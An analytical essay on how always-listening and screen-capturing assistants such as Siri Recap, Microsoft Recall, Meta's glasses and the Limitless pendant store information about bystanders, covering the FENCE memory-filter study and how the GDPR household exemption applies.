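Recognizing the wearer's voice might help more. Victoria Song, who tested Siri Recap for The Verge, found that the watch has trouble telling when the wearer is in a conversation, because Apple chose not to train the feature on the wearer's voice. Tangermann (2026) reports in *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* that Song's watch summarized TikTok videos as though they were part of Song's life. Apple made this choice for privacy, but it may have protected the wearer when bystanders needed protection more. If the wearer agreed to store a voiceprint on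 the phone, the watch could ignore conversations in which that voice never speaks. It would miss lectures and still summarize the barista's half of a chat with the wearer, but it would probably have ignored the other customers.

A second hands-on review was less alarming but hardly more favorable. After two weeks with the beta, MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) found it "clear that the privacy safeguards limit its usefulness". This is compatible with what Cox found. Leaving out speaker labels makes the notes much less useful to the wearer, who might read that somebody promised to book the restaurant but not who. The omission did very little to protect Cox's partner, because Cox knew whose therapy session it was.

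Some recaps were also inaccurate. Cox's partner said the recap of the therapy session misrepresented it, and Cox noticed mistakes in others, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026). Live Rewind's chime was so quiet that people in conversation sometimes didn't hear it, and in one café Cox couldn't hear it either.

This evidence comes from a few journalists using beta software, and none of them measured how often the watch summarizes other people's conversations. Cox also had Siri Recap set to listen all day, and a watch scheduled to listen during working hours would pick up less at home. Still, the watch summarized a therapy session within one weekend, so bystanders can't rely on Apple's preference for the wearer's own conversations.

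### Whether there is anything to hand over

Apple's promise that there is no audio recording to produce seems justified. If the system works as Apple describes, Fortuna expects that neither a subpoena nor a full copy of the phone's storage would turn up any audio. That protects Chloe from some serious harms, because nobody can play her voice to her employer, post it online, or go back to the sound for details the summary left out.

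But a person who asks about the conversation in the kitchen usually wants to know what Chloe said, and the recap may well tell them. In *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026), the blogger Dr. Drang accuses Apple of "slicing the baloney pretty thin" when it says that the watch doesn't record audio, and asks whether a transcription isn't "a type of saving". Wiley Hodges, another writer in Tsai's collection, praises Apple for making the features optional and letting wearers schedule them, but still counts an "enduring record" among the qualities they share with surveillance products.

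Chloe's protection depends on whom the requester approaches. Apple has no sound to produce, and it can't read the synced recaps because it doesn't hold the keys. Ben can read them, so a court could order him to produce them. Anyone who can unlock his phone could also read them, and Dana may know his passcode. Encryption doesn't prevent either kind of access, because the recaps are readable on Ben's phone.

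Automatic deletion helps more than discarding the sound. If the recap expires after a week and Ben hasn't saved or exported it, it won't be in the Siri app when a demand arrives in the second week. Deletion gives Apple a better argument than the missing recording does, because it covers the text, which is what people would ask for. But it is a weaker promise, because Ben can keep the text with one tap.

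The missing recording can even make things worse for the person in the summary. Apple lets wearers edit their recaps, and it warns that recaps may omit important details or get them wrong. Suppose Chloe said she would never take clients with her when she resigns, and the recap lists "taking clients" among the key points. She can't play the conversation back to show what she said. A court would presumably treat the recap about as cautiously as notes Ben had typed from memory, but her employer might be less careful.

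Gruber also defends Apple more broadly, arguing that wearable recorders are inevitable and that it is better for a company with a limited, privacy-minded version to reach the market before devices that save sound all day. This is a decent argument for preferring Apple's watch to such a recorder. It is less persuasive to the barista, who would otherwise have been talking near a watch without these features.

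### The New Hampshire review and the release

Lauren Weinstein, who runs a privacy mailing list, objected on the day of the announcement. The message, *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio* (Weinstein, 2026), warns that the features look legally problematic in many states, some of which require everyone in a conversation to consent to a recording. Fortuna found that Apple's paper never really addresses such laws.

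The Data Privacy Unit of the New Hampshire Department of Justice is "actively reviewing" the features and has been in contact with Apple, as Cox (2026) reports in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features*. The department said it takes seriously concerns about technology that "may capture or retain audio" of people without their knowledge or consent. The word "capture" could be important because Apple's best answers concern what the watch retains, and they would not settle a complaint about listening. The department has not accused Apple of breaking any law, and it declined to comment further during the review.

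Other states have done less. The Illinois attorney general's office encouraged affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond to Cox's questions. New legislation is also possible, since Ilana Beller of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, brought up the watch at a meeting of around 80 state lawmakers and staff from across the country.

The review comes shortly before many more people are likely to get the features. They first appeared in a developer test version of watchOS 27.3 on November 3, 2026. By December 7 Apple had issued a release candidate, normally the last test version before the public one, according to the news site that published Levytam's *New Hampshire DOJ Examines Apple Watch's Live Rewind and Siri Recap* (2026). Apple had not given a firm date for the wider release, and it plans to keep the beta label on both features after that release.

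Siri Recap and Live Rewind will work only in English at first, and only with an iPhone 16 or later. They are not available in China and will not initially be available in the European Union. Apple doesn't give a reason for the EU delay. It may have nothing to do with European privacy law or people like Chloe, because both features require Siri AI, the new version of Apple's assistant, which Apple is also withholding from iPhones and watches in the EU at first.

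## Microsoft Recall and Meta's glasses, which keep the record

Apple's watch discards audio almost immediately, and the summary it leaves can expire within a week. Microsoft Recall and Meta's AI glasses keep the original material for months. Recall stores screenshots on the user's PC, while Meta holds the voice recordings from its glasses.

### What Recall saves

Recall is a Windows 11 feature that takes snapshots of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search them later. It runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip that can run AI models without an internet connection. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, it doesn't record audio or continuous video.

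Suppose Ben has Recall switched on, and Chloe sends him her news in writing instead of telling him in the kitchen. Recall can save the message as soon as Ben opens it on his PC. If she tells him over a video call, Recall may save images of her face but won't save her words unless the call shows captions.

Recall stores each snapshot with the time, the window title and how long Ben used the app. Text recognition on the PC extracts the words in the picture. Recall also converts the images and text into embeddings and puts them in a search index, so Ben can search by describing what he remembers ("Chloe's appointment") without knowing where he saw it. He can then open the snapshot and copy text from it.

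At one snapshot every five seconds, eight hours at the screen would produce up to 5,760 pictures, about nine times as many as SenseCam took automatically in a day. Recall can also return results about how people in a picture seem to feel, so it might help Ben find the video call in which Chloe looked upset. Apple, by contrast, removes signs of tone from its summaries. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* says that Recall's results about feelings don't involve facial recognition, but that other clues in a picture, such as the number on an athlete's jersey, can still identify someone.

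### The objections to the 2024 design

Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024. Researchers who examined an early version found that it didn't encrypt its screenshots and kept its database as plain text, which they could read with an ordinary database viewer. Recall was also on unless users opted out.

Willison (2024) objected that malware could now target a single file holding "huge amounts of valuable information". Willison quotes a test with an off-the-shelf program for stealing data. Microsoft's security software detected the program but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the program had stolen the Recall data.

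A thief who copied the Recall database got more than the documents the user had chosen to save. The database also contained web pages the user had glanced at and messages the user had since deleted. Keeping the data on the PC didn't help much, because the thief's program was running there too.

In June 2024 Microsoft restricted the planned release of Recall to volunteer testers. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* promised that Recall would decrypt snapshots only when the user signed in.

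### The redesign

Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a system with much stronger protections. Recall stays off for each user of the PC until that user turns it on. It encrypts the search index, as well as every snapshot under its own key. Only code inside an enclave, a protected area of memory closed even to the PC's administrator, can use the keys. Searches run inside the enclave, and only the results leave it.

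Users have to sign in with Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for recognizing a face or fingerprint, to open Recall. The permission times out, and Recall limits how quickly anyone can send it queries. Microsoft's security team spent months trying to break the design, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same.

Most of these changes are recall rules. They restrict who can search the record, but Recall still saves nearly everything the user looks at. They help with some of the kitchen device's problems. That device puts everyone's conversations in Dana's account, whereas if Dana and Ben share a PC but have separate accounts, Dana can't search Ben's snapshots from hers. Ben can still search everything Chloe sends him.

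The sign-in check is also weaker than it sounds. Recall requires a face or fingerprint during setup but accepts a PIN afterwards, in case a sensor breaks, and Dana may well know Ben's PIN. Avram Piltch, who tried the redesigned version for Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, got in with a four-digit PIN and could also browse the snapshots from another computer through a remote-access program.

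Malware remains a problem because snapshots have to leave the enclave to be displayed, and other software may then be able to get at them. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reports that the Swiss technologist Alexander Hagenah demonstrated such an attack on a recent version, using only an ordinary user's privileges. Microsoft maintains that Recall is safe. The redesign should protect the snapshots on a stolen laptop fairly well, but it looks less reliable against a program that is already running when Ben opens Recall.

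The University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned in April 2025 that Recall poses "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and urged the university's administrators to disable it.

### How long snapshots last

Recall limits how much space its snapshots take up and can also limit how long it keeps them. By default it can use 25 gigabytes on a PC with 256 gigabytes of storage, 75 on one with 512, and 150 on one with a terabyte or more. The largest allowance exceeds the size of Gordon Bell's entire archive in 2005. When the space runs out, Recall deletes the oldest snapshots first.

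Users can also have snapshots expire after 30, 60, 90 or 180 days. The default seems to depend on the version of Windows. Microsoft says snapshots have no time limit unless the user sets one, but a policy text for business and education editions, *Set maximum duration for storing snapshots used by Recall*, gives a default of 90 days. If both limits apply, Recall deletes a snapshot when it reaches either one.

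A space limit is a poor way to set when a record expires because the timing depends on how the owner uses the PC. Chloe's message might last a few months if Ben uses his PC heavily, and much longer if he rarely opens it. A time limit at least gives her a date, though she would have to ask Ben what it is.

### What the filters miss

Recall also has filters, including one for sensitive information that is on by default. If this filter detects information such as passwords, national ID numbers or credit card numbers, Recall doesn't save the snapshot.

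Piltch tested this filter on a preview version in late 2024. It worked on the payment pages of two online shops, where Recall saved only a blank form or the screens before and after it. It failed in three other places:

- a Notepad window containing a username, a password and a credit card number next to the words "Capital One Visa";
- a loan application in PDF form, with a name, date of birth and Social Security number;
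- a homemade web page that asked the user to enter a credit card number.

This was one person's test of an early version, with examples designed to probe the filter, which Microsoft promised to improve. The test can't show how often the current filter fails. But people do type personal details into PDF forms and text files, so the examples weren't unusual.

A user can also name apps and websites that Recall should ignore. The website filter works only in certain browsers. According to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*, a snapshot can still show a filtered site's name in a background tab or the browser's history, or a post from that site embedded in a news article. If Ben filtered a clinic's website after looking up Chloe's treatment, the site's name could still appear in his snapshots.

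The bigger gap for Chloe is that a detector for card numbers and passwords isn't designed to flag "I start treatment in March and I'm quitting my job". Apple's list of exclusions has much the same weakness. Ben could protect her by filtering out his whole messaging app, but he would lose one of the places where he is most likely to search for something he has forgotten.

### Why a disappearing message can survive

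Several messaging apps let people send messages that delete themselves. In Signal, which is encrypted, the sender can set a timer, and when the timer runs out, the app deletes the message for both the sender and the recipient.

The timer controls only the app's own copy. When Ben opens a disappearing message from Chloe on his PC, Recall may take a snapshot of it and keep that in its own store. A minute later the app deletes the message, but the snapshot stays until Ben deletes it or it reaches one of Recall's limits. A message that Chloe meant to last one minute can therefore remain searchable for three months or longer. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* points out that the same applies to view-once photos and videos.

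Signal now prevents Recall from capturing its window on Windows 11 by default. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that the app marks its window as copyright-protected, as a film service does, so any screenshot of it comes out blank. Signal used this workaround because Microsoft gave developers no setting that would block Recall alone. The workaround also blocks screenshots that users take on purpose, and it may interfere with screen readers and magnifiers for people with impaired vision, so Signal lets users turn it off after a warning.

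Chloe's protection depends on the setting on Ben's computer, because hers covers only her own device. If Ben has turned that setting off, or they use an app that doesn't block screenshots, Recall can save what she sends.

Signal had never claimed that disappearing messages would stop a determined recipient. When it introduced a default timer, jimio (2021) wrote in *Embrace ephemerality with default disappearing messages* that the feature isn't for situations "where your contact is your adversary", because the contact can always photograph the screen. Ben isn't Chloe's adversary and would never photograph her message. But he may have turned on Recall months ago to find a web page he had lost, and it can keep her message without either of them deciding that it should.

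Recall already ignores private browsing windows, and jlund argues that private messaging apps deserve at least as much caution. This seems to me the right default, since a chat window usually contains other people's private information as well as the user's.

 A setting that blocked Recall alone would also leave screen readers and deliberate screenshots working.

### Recall in late 2026

Recall became available on Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, and Microsoft still labels it a preview. According to GeekWire, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run it in April 2026. GeekWire also cites a January report that Microsoft was rethinking the feature.

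In October 2026, news emerged of Context Vault, or Project Pantheon, a more modest alternative to Recall. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* describes an app that users would have to install themselves and fill by hand, with no automatic snapshots. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) calls it a cloud program and says it has no launch date.

Context Vault would presumably collect far less about people like Chloe, because Ben would have to choose to save her message. It might also help Ben less, if the SenseCam trial's finding about students and automatic pictures holds. And if the vault stores its contents in the cloud, Microsoft could hold material that Recall keeps on the PC.

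### What Meta keeps from its glasses

Meta's glasses normally wait for the wearer to say "Hey Meta" or press the touchpad. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), in effect since July 22, 2025, covers what the wearer says next and any background sound. If Ben asks his glasses for a song while Chloe is talking, Meta may receive part of her sentence.

The one-year limit on Meta's recordings also covers the transcripts. Meta stores both by default to improve its products, including by training its speech technology. It also stores recordings that the glasses make by accident. Meta deletes these within 90 days of detecting the mistake, but any it fails to detect can stay for the full year. Chloe is especially exposed to these mistakes, because Ben doesn't know that the glasses are recording and can't warn her.

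Software and trained reviewers process the stored material. A reviewer might check whether the glasses played the next song when the wearer asked. Meta says it limits what reviewers can access and changes the pitch of the recordings they hear. The altered pitch makes a voice harder to recognize, but it doesn't hide a name or a remark about medical treatment.

The wearer can delete recordings and transcripts in the Meta AI app, and Meta then stops using them to improve its products. But according to the notice, only Ray-Ban Stories, an earlier model, has a switch that turns off the storage of recordings. When storage is off, Meta deletes each recording immediately after processing it, and the voice controls still work. This suggests that answering a simple command doesn't require storing the recording for a year, although Meta AI on the newer glasses does more than those voice controls.

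These rules suit glasses that record short commands. If Meta applied them to a continuous mode like VisionClaw's, "background sound" could include everything people said near the wearer all day, and a one-year limit would be much harder to defend.

### When the keeper changes

The Limitless pendant is a wearable microphone that records, transcribes and summarizes conversations. Meta bought its maker, Limitless, in December 2025, and the service stopped operating in several countries.

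Limitless' *Privacy* says full recordings stay in the wearer's account until the wearer deletes them or closes the account. Wearers can instead set the audio to expire after a day, week, month or year and keep the transcripts. This resembles Apple's approach, except that the wearer has to choose it and the text is a full transcript.

The company mostly advises people near the device to talk to the wearer. In *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant*, Liou explains that a white light shows when the device is recording, that wearers must get consent, and that anyone can ask them to turn it off. Liou tells people with concerns about how their audio will be used to "reach out to the person who recorded you", but also gives a contact address at the company.

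This is sensible advice for getting a recording deleted, since the wearer controls it. It is less useful for finding out what the company does with it, because Ben probably knows little about that. Limitless may use the recording to train AI models, including those of its affiliates, and may pass it to suppliers that transcribe and summarize it.

Suppose Chloe agreed to let Ben record her in November 2025. She might have been comfortable with Ben and an independent company having the recording, but a month later that company belonged to Meta, which presumably now counts as one of the affiliates. In Nissenbaum's terms, the recipient may have changed even though nobody played or forwarded the recording. Ben could delete the recording or close his account, but Chloe has no account, so she might never hear about the sale.

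When a company withdraws its service from a country, wearers have a good reason to export their recordings before the service ends. Any expiry date set in the app no longer applies to the exported files.

Recall's snapshots are stored on Ben's PC, so they would not pass to the buyer in this way if Microsoft sold the product. A software update could still change what Recall does with them. Microsoft promises that any future option to share the data will require "fully informed explicit action by the user", but the user is again Ben, not Chloe.

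### Who controls each store

| Store | Who can read it | Who can delete it | Who might have to hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall snapshots | Anyone who can sign in as the user | The user | The user |
| Meta's voice recordings | The wearer and Meta's reviewers | The wearer and Meta | Meta or the wearer |
| Limitless recordings | The wearer, people the wearer shares them with, and suppliers that process them | The wearer | Limitless or the wearer |

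Storing the record locally means fewer people can read it. A court or police force also has to approach Ben or seize his PC, so he will probably know about the demand, whereas a demand for voice recordings can go straight to Meta. But Recall may hold months of nearly everything Ben has read, while Meta's recordings should mostly be short commands with some background sound. Someone who got into both stores could easily learn more about Chloe from Recall.

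Chloe can't delete anything from these stores herself, so she would have to ask Ben. How easily he could help depends on the product. In Recall he can search for her name and delete the results, though he may miss snapshots that are about her but don't include her name. In the Meta AI app he would have to work out which recordings of his voice commands also picked her up in the background. Limitless can help wearers recognize the same speaker across recordings, so her remarks might be easiest to find there.

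## FENCE, a filter on what enters an assistant's memory

Ben would have less to find and delete if his assistants had never saved Chloe's news. Apple and Microsoft already filter out things like passwords, but a remark about treatment or a resignation gets through. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes FENCE, a much broader filter for chatbots. The user picks categories of information once, and FENCE then keeps any conversation involving them out of the assistant's long-term memory. The assistant can still use the information during that conversation.

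Existing controls handle this badly. Turning memory off loses everything, and a temporary chat only helps people who open one before they start typing. Anyone who realizes halfway through that a chat has become private has to search for the resulting memories and delete them.

### What people wanted a chatbot to forget

Xu and colleagues recruited people who had used a chatbot for at least a month and had wished it would forget something. The 146 participants described 179 such incidents. Three researchers sorted the first 30 incidents into 14 categories, and a fifteenth, stigmatized or taboo activities, emerged later. The last 50 participants added no new categories. Two researchers then labeled the incidents independently and agreed well (κ = .83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

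Several categories, such as health, finances, ethnic background and religious or political beliefs, also appear in privacy laws. Others are missing from the usual legal lists:

- negative self-image, such as feeling unattractive or incompetent;
- emotional vulnerability, such as loneliness, shame or despair;
- conflicts with friends, coworkers or neighbors;
- adverse events, such as a bereavement or an eviction;
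- career-sensitive information, such as a job search or poor performance at work.

The last of these covers Chloe's resignation. Xu and colleagues point out that someone may be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in tech, but not that they are job hunting while still employed. Both facts are about work, but only the second could get them into trouble with their employer.

Telling people to be more careful wouldn't help much. Some participants had shared more than they intended while distressed, drunk or short of sleep, and others needed advice that the chatbot couldn't give without the details.

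The survey doesn't show how common these wishes are, because every participant had already had one. All were English-speaking adults in the United States.

### How the filter works

1. During setup, FENCE shows the user all 15 categories, already switched on. The user can switch off any of them, then or later.
2. When the user sends a message, a small language model running locally labels it with every category that applies. A message about a breakup that asks whether to see a doctor gets three labels: emotional vulnerability, romantic relationships and health.
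3. If any label matches a category that is switched on, FENCE puts the whole conversation into a "Vanishing" state. Nothing in it enters memory, and after 24 hours FENCE deletes it from the chat history too. The user can extend this to three days or a week.
4. A banner names the categories that FENCE detected. From there the user can change the conversation to "Protected", which keeps it in the history but out of memory, or to "Normal", which lets it into memory.

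FENCE protects the user from unwanted reminders in later chats and from people who get into the account. It does little to protect the user from the company behind the assistant. The prototype labels messages locally but sends the conversation to Google's Gemini to write the reply, and Xu and colleagues' design does not cover training, staff access or breaches at the provider.

Anthropic's chatbot Claude already uses a simpler filter of this kind. By default, it does not store topics such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Users can choose to include these topics, and Anthropic says that Claude shows a notice the first time it declines to save something for this reason. Xu and colleagues note that Anthropic's list doesn't mention career-sensitive information. If Ben told Claude about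 Chloe, Claude might leave out her treatment but remember that she is resigning.

### The comparison with deleting memories afterwards

Xu and colleagues tested FENCE on 15 people in video sessions of about an hour. Each person used two versions of a chatbot preloaded with 12 memories and 8 earlier conversations. In one version, participants could inspect and delete memories after the chatbot saved them. The other had the same controls plus FENCE.

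The researchers wrote a fictional scenario for each participant, based on something that person had once wanted an AI to forget. Each participant sent the same prepared message in both versions, in an order that varied between participants. They then imagined that they didn't want the chatbot to keep the information, and took whatever action seemed appropriate, or none.

Without FENCE, only three of the 15 participants found the memory page on their own. Seven asked the chatbot to forget, and two deleted the conversation. One of the seven asked it to forget a phone number, then asked for the number to test it. The chatbot said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant didn't believe the chatbot.

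| Measure | Median, deleting afterwards | Median with FENCE | Participants who rated FENCE better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (out of 7) | 5.75 | 6.25 | 10 |
| Understanding what the memory does (out of 5) | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Trust (out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Mental effort (out of 9, lower is better) | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in effort was not (p = .288 after correction for multiple tests). People had less to clean up with FENCE, but they had to choose categories and think about exceptions.

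I would trust the deletion result more than the ratings. If most people can't find the delete button when a researcher has just asked them to deal with a memory, few will find it at home. The ratings are first impressions from people who already wanted something like FENCE. FENCE's setup also explained how the memory worked, which may account for some of the gain in understanding.

Xu and colleagues also argue that the extra protection didn't make the assistant less useful, since participants rated FENCE higher for meeting their requirements. But a missing memory causes problems weeks later, when the assistant needs a fact it didn't keep, and this study couldn't measure that.

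### Two ways to get Chloe's news wrong

Suppose Ben asks a chatbot with FENCE how to support Chloe, who starts treatment in March and is about to resign. FENCE can wrongly let Chloe's news into memory or keep out something Ben needs.

The first mistake depends on the model that labels the messages. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 real and synthetic messages that three researchers had labeled by hand. The local model that FENCE uses found 82% of the labels that applied, and 68% of the labels it gave were correct. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash found 94%, and a similar share of its labels were correct, but using it would mean sending every message to Google.

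If health were the only relevant category switched on, the local model would let Chloe's news through about 18% of the time. If the career category were on too, the news would get through only when the model missed both labels, or about 3% of the time if the misses were independent. They probably aren't, because a vague message ("she's starting it in March, then handing in her notice") makes both labels harder to spot. Ben may also have switched the career category off so that the assistant remembers his own job. One participant kept professional background in memory for much the same reason.

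FENCE excludes whole conversations, so when it detects the treatment, it keeps out the resignation too. But it also keeps out the date of the appointment, which Ben needs to drive Chloe there. Participants noticed this problem. One had chats with months of unrelated material and didn't want to lose it all over one private passage. The same person said a novelist would want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, which FENCE would label correctly and then discard.

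Allergies are a particularly awkward case. Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of a sensitive fact worth remembering, because it matters when Claude suggests recipes. If Chloe often comes to dinner, Ben has a good reason to want her allergy stored too, although it is someone else's health information.

Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults, and seven welcomed an assistant that remembered their disability or other facts about their bodies, because it saved them from explaining again. One complained that a smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind". A health filter that is on by default would make all seven repeat themselves until they found the setting to turn it off.

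The interviews also show the opposite mistake. One participant had told an assistant that caregivers help in the morning. Whenever it suggested a glass of water before bed, it added that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there. That participant couldn't say in advance when the fact would be relevant. Four of the eight people who discussed controls on individual messages didn't want them. Two participants judged a reminder by whether it was relevant to the task at hand. A filter on storage can't check that, but a rule applied at recall might.

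Xu and colleagues think it is worse to store too much than too little, because a user can add a missing fact but can't easily undo an unwanted memory. This seems right for Chloe's diagnosis but less convincing for the appointment. FENCE deletes the whole conversation after 24 hours by default, so Ben has one day to notice he will need the date. Making "Protected" the default would give him longer, but anyone who opened his account could then read the conversation.

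### When the speaker never chose to tell the assistant

Xu and colleagues want the filter to check information before it enters memory, so that it also covers emails, files and other sources an assistant can draw on. In principle it could check transcripts from Dana's kitchen too, but the participants in their study had chosen to tell a chatbot something, whereas Chloe was talking to Ben.

Dana would choose which categories Dana's device protects. Participants in the FENCE study disagreed about what to protect. Four kept all 15 categories, while another thought race and religion were less of a concern because a stranger could readily know them. That is a reasonable view about one's own information, but a kitchen device would apply it to guests' information too.

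Dana would also see the banner and control the override. FENCE would have kept Chloe's news out of the assistant's memory, but a vanishing conversation stays in the history for a day, so Dana could come downstairs, read the news and switch the conversation to "Normal".

False alarms would also be a much bigger problem. Judging by the test results, the local model wrongly adds any given category to about 4.5% of the messages where it doesn't belong. At that rate, 100 harmless remarks checked against all 15 categories would collect about 67 false labels, and a single one excludes the whole conversation. Ordinary talk probably produces far fewer, since most of the test messages were sensitive in some way, but even a tenth of that rate would nearly always exclude the conversation. The device would then save almost nothing from an evening in the kitchen. That may be a good retention rule, but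 a device could follow it without a classifier. Filtering each remark separately would save more, but then detecting the remark about the treatment would no longer keep out the one about the resignation.

Owners and bystanders also want different things. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China about six imagined situations. Bystanders were more worried about their privacy than wearers were about affecting bystanders' privacy (5.07 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale). The difference was largest at a private party among friends, the situation most like Dana's kitchen. Across all six situations, bystanders wanted prior consent and limits on sharing significantly more than wearers were willing to offer them.

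Wang and colleagues report no significant overall gap between the two groups on the survey's questions about automatic deletion and how long the wearer keeps the data. An expiry date for the data may therefore be easier to negotiate than consent, although the result doesn't prove that the two groups agree.

Depending on the situation, 31% to 39% of bystanders expected to ask for deletion, and 52% to 80% expected to try to avoid the camera, which would do little to avoid a microphone. These are predictions by mostly young, educated people, and in Hoyle's field study of wearable cameras, bystanders almost never objected. A rule that applies only if Chloe complains would therefore probably fail to protect most of the people it should.

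Wang and colleagues then had ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer, rate 12 ways to protect bystanders. Wearers rated asking for permission through bystanders' phones 5.8 out of 7 for protection but only 2.6 for ease of use. Several participants thought it unfair to make bystanders do the work. Both groups thought switching the camera off automatically in sensitive places protected bystanders best. This supports FENCE's preference for automatic rules, although a rule based on places would have to treat Dana's kitchen as sensitive.

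Owners sometimes want to keep what the people they record would want deleted. Ma, Govers and colleagues (2026), in *Black Mirror?*, analyzed 5,053 social media comments about the Looki L1, a wearable camera that automatically selects clips and makes them searchable. Some commenters hoped it would help people with dementia. Others looked forward to having proof in disputes with partners and friends ("The amount of arguments I could win"). FENCE's categories for relationships and conflict would remove much of this evidence, but an owner who bought the device for that purpose would switch them off.

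People may accept a listening assistant if it asks first. In a survey of 50 people for *REMORA* (2026), a voice-based memory assistant, 92% were at least slightly concerned about a system that stores conversations, but 64% said yes or maybe to a consent-based listening assistant. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026), however, presents an assistant that listens continuously and offers its wearer hints, and leaves whoever deploys it to handle bystanders' consent and set a retention policy for the wearer's profile.

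Another option is to filter by speaker rather than by subject. MeMic, a wearable microphone covered in the survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), records only when the wearer speaks. In a study of 150 people who watched videos of it, MeMic scored better than continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear. It can still pick up other people who talk at the same time, and the wearer's own words can reveal a lot. If Ben wears the device and asks Chloe "When does the treatment start?", his question alone reveals that she is ill.

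A version of FENCE for the kitchen could keep every category switched on for everyone except the owner, and let only the speaker override the filter. That again raises the problem of storing guests' voiceprints. The filter would also need better categories, because the current ones come from things people regretted typing to a chatbot. People who have been overheard might care more about gossip, jokes or a promise they didn't keep, so Xu and colleagues' survey would be worth repeating with them.

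## European data protection law and the person overheard

With a filter like FENCE, Dana decides what the kitchen device may remember about Chloe. European Union law gives Chloe rights whether or not Dana agrees. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. If Dana's kitchen is in an EU country, the regulation covers the audio of Chloe's remark, the transcript, the summary and any line about her in Ben's profile, even an inaccurate one.

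The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or organization that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on a controller's instructions. Chloe can enforce her rights only against a controller, and it isn't obvious who the controller is when the device belongs to a friend.

### "In case it is useful" as a purpose

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR limit what a controller may store. Purpose limitation requires it to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to reuse the data in ways that conflict with them. Data minimization restricts the data to what is necessary for those purposes. Storage limitation lets the controller keep data in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. The last two principles depend on the first, because a controller that defines its purpose broadly enough can claim to need all the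 data indefinitely.

In a 2013 opinion on the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulators wrote that purposes such as "future research" or "improving users' experience" are usually not specific enough without more detail. "Remember everything in case it is useful" is vaguer than either. In arguing for total capture, Bell and Gemmell come close to admitting that it has no specified purpose.

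A vendor could write a better statement of purpose, such as "let the people who live here search conversations held in this room". This describes what a memory aid does and may well be specific enough. The next issue is minimization, which concerns whether such a search needs the sound, every guest and every subject. Apple's watch suggests that it doesn't need the sound for long. Students did benefit from SenseCam's automatic pictures, which suggests that a fuller record can help, but they were recording their own days. Even if a fuller record helps Dana remember more, that doesn't show that the device needs Chloe's medical news.

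The controller has to choose a retention period and be able to defend it, because the storage limitation principle doesn't set a number of days. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants that keeping data until the user asks for its deletion does not comply with the principle. Limitless keeps full recordings this way unless the wearer sets an expiry date. Deleting the audio isn't enough if the remaining text still identifies Chloe.

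Purpose limitation also restricts later uses of a recording. If a device recorded Chloe so that Ben could look up a date, the company can't assume it may also train a model on that recording.

### Whether Dana has to comply

The GDPR doesn't apply to what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so keeping a personal address book doesn't make someone a controller.

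The leading case on the limits of the household exemption concerns František Ryneš, a homeowner in the Czech Republic whose windows had been broken several times. In 2007 he put a camera under the eaves of his house. It filmed the entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite, and saved the pictures to a disk that overwrote itself when full. After another attack, the footage led the police to two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. In December 2014 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the exemption is narrow and doesn't cover a camera that films even part of a public space. The Court said that the wish to protect one's home and family could still justify the filming under the ordinary rules.

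Dana's device listens inside a private home for the household's own use, so Dana is probably exempt. A watch that summarizes strangers' conversations in a café is a harder case. Read literally, *Ryneš* rules out the exemption for any recording in public, but the Board's 2019 guidelines on video devices treat a tourist who films a holiday and shows it only to friends and family as exempt. A watch that listens all day seems closer to Ryneš's camera than to the tourist's, because it records continuously and picks up people who have nothing to do with the wearer.

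Dana could also lose the exemption by sharing what the device heard. In 2003 the Court denied the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had published a web page about fellow volunteers. The page said that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time, which the Court classed as health data. If Dana posted Chloe's news online, the result would presumably be the same.

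The exemption is only from the GDPR. Recording another person's private speech without authority is a crime in Germany, for instance, even in one's own home.

### Whether the company has to comply

According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. Dana's exemption therefore doesn't protect the company behind the device. A company that uses recordings to improve its products, as Meta does, is a controller for that use because it decides on it.

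A company that only stores and summarizes conversations for Dana might say it is merely a processor. If it is right, Chloe has nobody to turn to, because the only controller would be Dana, who is exempt.

She has a good reply in the Board's guidelines on controllers and processors, which reserve certain decisions for the controller, including which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who gets access. The maker of an ambient assistant makes most of these decisions when it designs the product, and Dana only picks from the options in the settings. The company therefore looks like a controller, perhaps jointly with Dana.

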